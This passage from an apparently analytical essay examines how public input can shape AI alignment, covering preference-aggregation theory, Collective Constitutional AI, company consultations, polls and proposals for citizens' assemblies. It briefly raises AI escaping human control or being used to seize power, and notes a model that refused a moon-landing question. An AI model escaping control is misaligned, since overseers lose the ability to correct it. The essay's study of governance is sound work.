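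Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose people compare only A and B, and each person's satisfaction with an answer runs from 0 to 1. If the 60 who prefer A rate it 0.6 and B 0.5, while the other 40 rate A at 0 and B at 1, average satisfaction is 0.36 with A and 0.70 with B. But if the 60 rate A at 1 and B at 0, while the 40 rate A at 0.5 and B at 0.6, the averages are 0.80 and 0.24. The developer can't distinguish the two cases if everyone picks the answer they prefer, because both produce the same 60–40 split.

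Researchers measure the possible loss by distortion, which is the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve divided by the average the method delivers, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. The loss depends on how reliably people pick the answer they prefer, which Halpern and colleagues represent by η. When η is large, standard training without the penalty for drift has a worst-case distortion of at least about η. No method that sees one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee less than about η/2. If η is 20, for example, standard training could deliver only about a twentieth of the achievable satisfaction, and even the best of these methods could deliver only about a tenth.

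More reliable annotators make the problem worse because their choices give less information about how strong their preferences are. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes pick B, which shows that the preference is weak, but a perfectly reliable annotator picks A every time, however weak the preference. These are worst cases, and they don't measure how much satisfaction is lost in real training.

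### Proposed remedies

One method that achieves the η/2 guarantee is Nash learning from human feedback. The developer looks for a mixture of answers that would win or tie, on average, against any other mixture, rather than scoring answers on a single scale. If there is a Condorcet winner, the mixture contains only that answer, so in the example the model would always give A. If majorities form a perfectly balanced cycle among three answers, the model gives each one a third of the time. This avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily, but a user who asked the same moral question twice might get opposite advice.

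A simpler improvement is to ask each person more questions. With one comparison per person, a developer can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views, because both produce a 50–50 result. With two, the developer can see whether each person's choices are consistent. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons are enough to identify the types of people in the population and then optimise for whichever goal the developer chooses, such as protecting the least satisfied.

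Developers could also train separate reward models for different groups, or adapt the model to each user. Many disagreements about tone or length would then disappear, because each person could have what they wanted. But people might hear mostly what they already believe. Personalisation also can't settle disputes about whether a chatbot should help with requests that might harm someone else.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) address such conflicts more directly, showing how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. They also consider annotators who exaggerate their preferences to pull the model their way. One remedy is to hold a separate vote on each choice the model will face and count only which side each person takes, so that exaggerating gains nothing. Their results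 assume that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of an answer's features, which makes the mathematics manageable but may miss much of what people care about.

### How far Arrow's theorem applies

Arrow's theorem applies most directly to the ideal case, in which a developer combines complete rankings of three or more fixed answers into one collective ranking. In that case, training that follows the Borda rule violates independence. Suppose the 40 annotators who ranked the answers B, C, A come to like C, the refusal, least and now rank them B, A, C. A moves into first place with 160 points to B's 140, although nobody has changed whether they prefer A or B. The Copeland rule can violate independence too.

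Actual training differs from Arrow's setting in several ways. A model doesn't have to follow one collective ranking, since it can give different answers to different users or vary its answers at random. Developers can ask how strongly people feel, which Arrow left out. Where annotators are judging facts, as when voters judge which policy is right, dropping Arrow's independence condition does little harm. Arrow's theorem does not make the failure to respect unanimous preferences unavoidable.

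Arrow's theorem shows that a developer who wants one ranking of answers to a contested question must give up something. It does not show that the public's views are useless as a guide. At present, a few employees usually choose what to give up, often without describing it as a choice.

### A constitution written by the public

Annotators judge answers one at a time. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, instead asked members of the public to write general rules. The two organisations used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares answers against a written list of principles, the constitution, and its choices replace many of the annotators'.

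Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, excluding people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals, 275 statements remained.

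The researchers then needed a voting rule. Polis sorted participants into two groups, of 708 and 386 people, according to how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 20% in the smaller group scores only 0.19, even though 69% of all participants agree with it.

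The public constitution consisted of the highest-scoring statements, with the cutoff set at about 0.72 so that it contained 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but it was much stricter than a majority vote, since either group could block a statement the other liked.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and meeting the needs of disabled people, and described good behaviour more often than bad. But participants had approved each principle separately, and the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Approving principles one by one doesn't settle what follows from them together, as with the village council that accepted both conditions for a bridge but rejected the bridge.

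The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The results were:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language questions (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 (± 9.1) | 8.0 (± 9.2) |
| Social bias | lower in all nine categories | higher in all nine categories |

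The bias test checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The gap was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis.

People also compared the models for safety. The scores differed by 22 points, which would correspond to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model people found safer.

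The models also behaved differently on disputed subjects. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. The public had asked for impartiality, and its model declined to answer political opinion questions more often. Partly because it declined more often, its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions across the whole political spectrum.

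Anthropic made little use of the public constitution. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company used it for a research model and later used one of its clauses to train a released model. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. According to Landemore, who campaigns for more public involvement, a small internal team wrote it with contributions from Claude and some outside experts, but not from the wider public. She also reports that Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Far more people took part than in 2023, but they were customers describing their hopes and did not vote on rules as the earlier participants had.

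### Consultations at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI began with a grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, which in 2023 chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to prototype ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says that what followed fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported.

OpenAI later looked more closely at its own rules, which it publishes as the Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each saw 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

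The 80% figure is weak evidence that the public endorses the Model Spec. Participants did not have to read the document, and OpenAI chose the requests. The company also acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have matched people's choices partly for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

Researchers and an AI model used the disagreements to draft changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified its rules on political content, turned down a proposal on tailored political content and postponed one on erotica. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants, and the study does not report whether the changes made any model behave better.

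A review was sensible because participants judged individual conversations and had no reason to consider what would happen if a million people made the same request. An answer that helps one person write a political message might help someone else flood an election with propaganda. But the review also let the company decide which public views counted, even though its own rules were in question.

Meta gave people more opportunity to discuss the issues. In 2022, it and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Two later Community Forums, in 2023 and 2024, each asked more than 1,000 people about generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep user data. These forums measured participants' opinions but did not test a model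 trained on their conclusions.

Ovadya and colleagues rate such exercises by how much power the company gives up. At level 0, the company decides alone. At level 1, the public informs its decision. At level 2, the public's decision takes effect unless the company rejects it by a procedure fixed in advance, and at level 3 the company can't reject it at all. The two highest levels also limit the company's control over when the public gets to decide. Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's public constitution and Meta's forums on AI at level 1. OpenAI's 2025 study seems to belong there, since the company could turn down any proposal.

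### The Habermas Machine

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using AI to help people agree with one another. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes their system, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can produce agreement.

British participants in small groups each wrote an opinion on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings using a voting rule that always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system produced a revised version.

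The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements also gave weight to dissenting views instead of just repeating the majority's. Results were similar with a group chosen to represent the British population.

This is good evidence that software can help strangers agree on wording, at a scale that would be expensive with human mediators. It is weaker evidence about whether they reach better decisions. The system did not check facts, so a group could converge on a mistake, and participants exchanged views only through the machine. The human mediators were also not professionals, which makes the 56% figure less impressive. The experiment did not change how any chatbot behaves towards its users, although a company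 could use the same method to draft a public constitution.

### Whether public input has improved a model

Landemore's claim that public input can make a model better rests on the 2023 constitution, the only one of these exercises that compared a model trained on the public's rules with an otherwise identical model. The public's model did better on one measure, social bias, and its general ability was almost as high.

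But the experiment compared one public document with one company document. An employee might have got the same improvement by adding a principle about disability, without consulting anyone. A different 1,000 Americans, or different choices by the researchers about which statements to keep, might have produced a constitution without that benefit. The researchers also had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow particular principles.

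There is even weaker evidence that the model suited people better, which is the most obvious reason to consult them. Raters found the two models about equally helpful, and the researchers did not ask participants whether the model reflected their wishes. A fairer test would be to train several models on constitutions written by separate random groups of the public, and several on constitutions written by separate teams of employees. Other members of the public would then judge the models without knowing who wrote each constitution.

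Even a clear success in that test would not answer Garrison Lovely's complaint that companies never ask the public whether the technology should exist. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists points where the public could have a say, and the first is a version of that question, asked separately for each use of AI.

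## Whether the arguments hold for a decision that cannot be undone

Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, and their parliament could change course thirty years later. A company that trains a chatbot on a bad constitution can write another. But voters might be unable to correct a decision to build superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, if the system escaped human control or its owners used it to seize power. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from decisions that people could revisit, so it may be a poor guide to this one.

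### Who wants the public to decide

The best-known demand for public consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 call to ban superintelligence until both scientists and the public are satisfied. Its signatories interpret it differently. The AI researcher Stuart Russell told the Future of Life Institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal demand for a global ban. The text allows both readings because the ban would end if developers met the conditions, and nobody knows whether they can.

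Lazar and Pascal want democracies to decide whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before they discuss guardrails for it. They point to human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. They don't think company consultations are enough, because a company that asks for the public's views still controls the agenda, and investors who have put in billions will expect a return. They also worry that if AGI governed better than people do, voters might hand it one decision after another until little was left for them to decide. That loss could be permanent even if the system never harmed anyone.

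In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a narrower plan for the United States. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would choose three constitutions for AI models, and companies that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of them.

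Other writers would limit the public's role or the number of people who have one. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that wider participation takes a lot of resources, duplicates what existing institutions do and can create moral problems. He would rather make the agencies that already govern technology more democratic. A legislature could ban superintelligence without any new assembly, but no legislature answers to everyone a dangerous system would put at risk.

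Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would follow if the first project to build AGI became so powerful that it was in effect a world government. The paper argues that this possibility strengthens the case for having a coalition of democracies run the project, with a fixed share of the votes for each country. Forethought holds these views weakly and does not claim that such a project would be best all things considered.

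### What people tell pollsters

Some pollsters have asked Americans directly about superintelligence. In a 2023 survey reported in Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, 63% of voters said regulation should aim to prevent it. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a Data for Progress poll of likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Other polls covered AI's pace in general. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) compares the wording of several, and IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives the results of a Politico poll in six Western countries.

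| Poll | What people were choosing between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Ways of developing superhuman AI, or not developing it | 64% against developing it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Supporting or opposing a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
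| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stopping or slowing "powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keeping the current pace, or moving faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | Stopping, slowing, keeping or speeding up the pace of "A.I. research and development" | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% current pace, 7% faster |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pausing to reduce risks, or continuing for the sake of significant benefits | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue, depending on the country |

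In every poll, more people wanted restraint than wanted to carry on. But support for stopping or slowing down was 77% in one September poll and 55% in another. News in the week between them may explain some of the gap, but the wording probably explains more. Quinnipiac offered a stop until someone had checked the systems' safety, while CBS offered a stop with no stated end. The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't define "strong public buy-in", so whoever wrote the poll question could largely determine whether the public had given it.

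Campaigners can also overstate a result. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 5% of respondents supported the present course of unregulated development, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He counted everyone who didn't support the present course as an opponent of the race, including anyone who was unsure.

### One developer who is too optimistic

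There is an argument for deciding together that doesn't depend on what the public wants. Suppose five companies could each build a system that would in fact do great harm. Each wants to build it only if it would be good for the world, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%. There is therefore a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. With N companies and an error probability of p, the chance is

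1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem after the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated what the prize is worth. In their model, the most optimistic company decides for everyone, and its optimism is likely to be greater when there are more companies. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. They describe the curse as the reverse side of Condorcet's theorem, since enlarging a group makes its average judgement more accurate but also makes its highest judgement more extreme.

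Suppose each company is also 10% likely to misjudge a good project as harmful. The rule for combining their judgements then makes an enormous difference:

| Who decides | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project fails to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any company may proceed alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| One company, chosen in advance, decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
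| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

This is a strong case for collective decisions, but it does little to show how large the group must be. Letting one arbitrary company decide for all five removes about three-quarters of the danger. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point with a rule that the tallest person decides. A vote among five chief executives reduces the danger much further, without involving the public. The model therefore gives Amodei and Altman a reason to bind themselves to a joint decision, but it does not explain why anyone else should join them.

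The table also assumes that the companies' errors are independent. If all five companies relied on the same faulty safety test and always made the same mistake, every figure in the table would be 10%. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also remove the advantage of voting.

Companies could avoid the curse without a vote if each demanded stronger evidence before acting. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and a company's estimate of its value is typically off by about one unit. If only one company could act, it should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. If two could act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. But this works only if the companies know how many others could act and all follow the same rule. National laws don't solve the problem when several countries could allow the project, because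 it can then go ahead if the most optimistic government allows it.

As Bostrom and colleagues themselves point out, a vote among developers may also leave out people who thought a project too dangerous and so never acquired the means to carry it out. If ten groups consider building superintelligence and the six most worried never start, only the four least worried get to vote. This is a good reason to include people outside the industry, though a few independent scientists might be enough.

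The main objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored a cautious majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although most people with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly show that more conformity would have done good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this as an admission that the historical record is against them, which is more than they concede. The record is least useful for irreversible risks, because it can't include a mistake that left no survivors to record it.

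### The mirror problem of vetoes

The last row of the table shows the opposite failure, where every company must agree and one unduly pessimistic company can block a good project. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block most resolutions.

The Statement on Superintelligence would give scientists and the public each a veto. If each group has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, both will approve a harmful system 1% of the time, but at least one will block a safe system 19% of the time.

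Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose wrongly going ahead is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly waiting, and projects are equally likely to be harmful or good. In the five-company example, requiring unanimity causes about one-twentieth of the expected damage that majority rule does, even though it blocks 41% of good projects. People who oppose vetoes over ordinary projects such as bridges may therefore have good reason to want them for decisions that cannot be undone.

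### How large a majority should settle it

An ordinary majority vote gives equal weight to wrongly going ahead and wrongly waiting. If wrongly going ahead is 1,000 times as bad, a society should go ahead only when the odds that the system is safe are better than 1,000 to 1.

In Condorcet's model, a small lead can justify high confidence in the majority's choice. If voters are right 60% of the time and make independent errors, each vote multiplies the odds in favor of its option by 1.5. Opposing votes cancel out, so only the lead matters. Starting from even odds, it takes a lead of 18 votes to push the odds that the majority is right past 1,000 to 1. An 18-vote lead gives the same odds whether the vote is 59 to 41 or 500,009 to 499,991.

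Nobody should risk a catastrophe on the second of those results. A million independent voters who were each right 60% of the time would almost never come so close to a tie, so such a close count would be evidence that the actual voters were less competent or less independent than assumed in the model.

This reassurance disappears when voters share the same evidence. Suppose they all rely on the same safety tests, which are wrong one time in five, as the survey of the riverbank was. Even a huge majority for "safe" then reflects only the test results, so the odds of safety are at most 4 to 1, whatever the margin. Going ahead would carry at least a one in five chance of a loss 1,000 times as bad as waiting, so even a unanimous electorate should wait.

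More kinds of evidence would help where more voters wouldn't. Suppose five tests each mislead people one time in five, and their errors are independent. If all five favour safety, the odds of safety are 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1. The same reasoning applies to the "broad scientific consensus" that the Statement on Superintelligence demands. A thousand researchers who all trust one test provide less reassurance than five small teams who use different ones.

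The figure of 1,000 is only an assumption, and the odds needed to justify going ahead depend on it. If wrongly going ahead were three times as bad as wrongly waiting, odds of 4 to 1 would be enough. Waiting also does harm that nobody can reverse. Americans expect AI to bring medical breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and some people would die before a delayed cure arrived. However, someone who counts all the people who might live in future centuries could put the figure in the millions.

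People who vote to wait can vote again later, an advantage that an analysis of a single vote leaves out. But this is also a danger, because a ban ends the first time they vote to lift it. If the public votes every year and has a 5% chance each time of approving a harmful system, independently of earlier votes, there is about a 40% chance that it will do so within ten years. This is a version of the unilateralist's curse in which the outcome depends on the year when voters are most optimistic, rather than on the most optimistic company.

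### Separating facts from values

Experts could judge how dangerous a system is, and the public could decide how much danger to accept. Xiyue (2026) defends a version of this division in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. Citizens' assemblies would say what society values and what risks it will bear, and later review whether institutions had respected those limits. Specialists would diagnose technical failures, because that work needs speed and expertise and may involve information that is dangerous to share.

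This division is sensible when experts roughly agree. Suppose an assembly will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. If every expert's estimate is far below that, the system clearly passes. But suppose one team puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 20. The ordinary average is about 2.5%, so the system fails. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use for estimates that differ by large factors, is about 0.07%, so the system passes. Somebody has to choose how to combine the estimates, and this choice can matter more than the limit the assembly set.

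Experts disagree about AI, and the most worried of them include people who work for the companies that build it. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low but put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%.

Values also affect when a fact counts as established. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't decide whether evidence for a claim is strong enough without considering how bad it would be to be wrong. They should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Experts therefore can't conclude from measurements alone that a technology is safe, and an assembly would have to tell them how much certainty it wanted.

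The public can't easily choose an acceptable risk without believing something about the facts. In the six countries Politico surveyed, between 55% and 65% of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Someone who wants a pause for that reason is judging both what will happen and what matters. If they are wrong about what will happen, their answer to the value question may also be wrong.

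### Competence without a track record

Jury theorems require voters who do better than chance, and the usual way to check this is to see how often they have been right before. Nobody has built superintelligence, so there are no earlier decisions about it to check. The first serious error might also be impossible to undo, so we cannot rely, as Dietrich and Spiekermann do, on people noticing and correcting their errors.

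Earlier AI systems provide some evidence, but a run of safe releases can occur even when the risk is serious, as could the safe record of four German reactors. After about 3,000 trials without a disaster, a risk of 1 in 1,000 per trial would still be just consistent with the record at the usual 95% confidence level. The calculation also applies only if the next system resembles the previous ones, and companies are trying to make it more capable.

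These difficulties apply equally to experts, company executives and the public. They undermine both the claim that a vote would find the right answer and the claim that someone else already knows it. Estlund's more modest defence, that democracy does better than a random choice, is no easier to check in this case. Arguments from a right to an equal say are unaffected, because they don't depend on voters being good judges.

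Before an assembly or a panel of experts ruled on superintelligence, organisers could at least test its members on smaller questions. Members could predict whether particular safeguards would survive an attack, and researchers could then check the predictions. A good score would be some evidence of judgement, but not strong evidence, because skill at predicting what today's systems do may not extend to a much more capable system.

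### Who counts as the people

If Americans voted to build superintelligence, they would put Indians and Nigerians at risk without consulting them. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three parties who could each carry out a project. Two of them think it would do good, but nearly all of the millions of others it would affect think it would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it may be fairer to consult everyone affected, but they leave the question open. There is also a case for excluding some parties. If five nations could each act and one says it will ignore the result of a vote, the other four may reasonably refuse it a vote, since it isn't giving anything up.

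A vote cannot settle who should vote because, as the political theorist Frederick Whelan pointed out in 1983, somebody would first have to decide who could take part in it. In practice, who is included may not always matter. More people favoured a pause than favoured continuing in each of the six countries in Politico's poll, so a joint vote among them would probably have gone the same way as six separate ones. But all six are rich Western democracies, and the poll does not show what people in China, India or Nigeria would choose.

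Forethought defends drawing the boundary around democracies. It cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. It also argues that the first expansions of representation bring most of the benefit. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from there to all 8 billion multiplies it by only 80.

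That calculation may be a reasonable way to think about how many moral outlooks a government takes into account, but not about who will be protected. Where states widened or restricted the vote, politicians mostly served the people who had it, so those outside the coalition would have good reason to expect less. Forethought suggests giving them major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. But if the project became a world government, nobody outside it could make it keep those promises.

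Forethought proposes fixing each country's voting power because advanced AI might allow a country to expand its population very quickly, for example with digital citizens. Under one person, one vote, the fastest-growing country could then take control. Suppose one member has 60 million people and 60% of the votes, and another has 40 million people and 40%. If the second grows to 400 million, fixed votes stop it from taking over, but each of its citizens then has a tenth of the influence of a citizen of the first. Forethought admits this tension. It also proposes that the arrangement expire after some years so that people can design a better one, although the members with the most power would have little reason to agree to a change.

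People who don't exist yet can't vote under any of these schemes. Forethought points out that they are most of the beings with a stake in the result, and uses this to play down the difference between a coalition and a global democracy. One could equally conclude that neither body is entitled to make an irreversible choice on its own. Landemore accepts that her proposed consultation would leave many people out, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women until later generations corrected this. Her reply depends on later generations being able to amend the decision, so it doesn't apply to an irreversible one.

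If organisers chose a citizens' assembly of 1,000 people at random from 8 billion, each person would have a 1 in 8 million chance of taking part. *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review in The Nation of Landemore's latest book, objects that her proposals try to rescue democracy by removing the democracy from it. This is harsh, since a random sample may reflect better than an election what people would think after studying the question. But an assembly would give nearly everyone only an equal chance of having a say, which matters to anyone who wants public control because everyone has a right to an equal say.

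### Who writes the question

Control over the options may matter more for superintelligence than for data centres or trade treaties, because the choice is easy to describe in different ways. A person could support a ban that lasts until scientists agree on safety but oppose a permanent one. The Sanders and Casar bill combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so its 68% support doesn't show how many people wanted each.

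The council in Frazier's proposal would have real power, but it couldn't decide the most basic question, whether anyone should build the next AI system. It would choose from constitutions submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A federal agency would check the submissions and could recommend changes as AI advanced. The council could influence how the government's AI systems behave, but companies could ignore it by giving up federal contracts.

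Landemore's plan for a fast global consultation depends on the companies in a different way. She would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and to combine the answers, because no government can reach so many people so quickly. She acknowledges that models have values of their own, and cites an Economist investigation that found 25 leading models often held more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. She suggests that several models could check one another, but their errors tend to coincide, and the companies that train them have a large financial interest in the result.

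An assembly might also settle on the wrong question because it meets too early. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* compares this to a world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s, which might have decided that air pollution was the urgent problem and left people thinking they had dealt with the matter. Its author expects that few assemblies would raise the risk of losing control of AI unless the organisers put it on the agenda. The organisers will influence the result whether or not they do so. The best they can do may be to let critics on each side choose some of the witnesses and let members add their own options.

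### Whether the public can decide in time

Deliberation takes months, and AI may change a great deal in that time. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were already setting up a permanent global assembly, but its first subject was the climate. Landemore proposes working at three speeds. Chatbots would produce a draft statement of what people want within months. Online discussions between people would then test and correct the draft, and national assemblies and referendums would lead to a global assembly that could replace it. If time ran out, there would at least be a draft. She expects the result to have influence like that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce. The Declaration's influence took decades to build, so similar influence would be little protection against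 a company about to finish a dangerous system.

Xiyue's better answer for emergencies is to decide in advance. An assembly could set limits on what officials may do in a crisis and specify what should trigger a halt, such as a model escaping its test environment. Officials could then act within hours, though this works only for dangers that somebody foresees.

Whether risky work pauses during the deliberation may matter more than how long the deliberation takes. The citizen board in Cambridge could spend four months on recombinant DNA because the city had already halted the riskier experiments. In 1974, scientists had similarly agreed to pause such research until they could meet to discuss its safety. If AI companies keep building while an assembly meets, they may settle the question before the assembly reports.

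Stopping everyone is harder when the competitors are in different countries. Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters who work together can catch a stag, but any of them may leave to catch a hare if he doubts that the others will stay. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two AI companies, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each company does best to slow down if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do the same. If both companies trust each other that much, they have reason to slow down without a world government forcing them.

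But if racing while the other slows down is worth 5, each company does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do. In that case, only a penalty for racing would help, not reassurance. Landemore and Tang believe the first description is right, because a temporary lead could end in disaster for the leader too. President Trump seems to believe something closer to the second. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September 2026, in remarks that Hendrix quotes.

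The public is divided on this as well. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that majorities in several of the six countries Politico polled would accept falling behind if that made AI safer. But CBS News found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China, and nearly half of Trump's voters told Politico's pollsters that the country shouldn't fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks. A public vote in one country could therefore speed up the race.

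Landemore and Tang argue that a slowdown needs a way to check that everyone is complying and a witness whom all sides believe. If the companies hired the evaluators and set the standards, the evaluations would not reassure a rival government. A global assembly would have less reason to favour any company or country. But its members couldn't inspect a data centre or a model themselves, so they would need technical inspectors, and the American and Chinese governments would both have to let those inspectors in.
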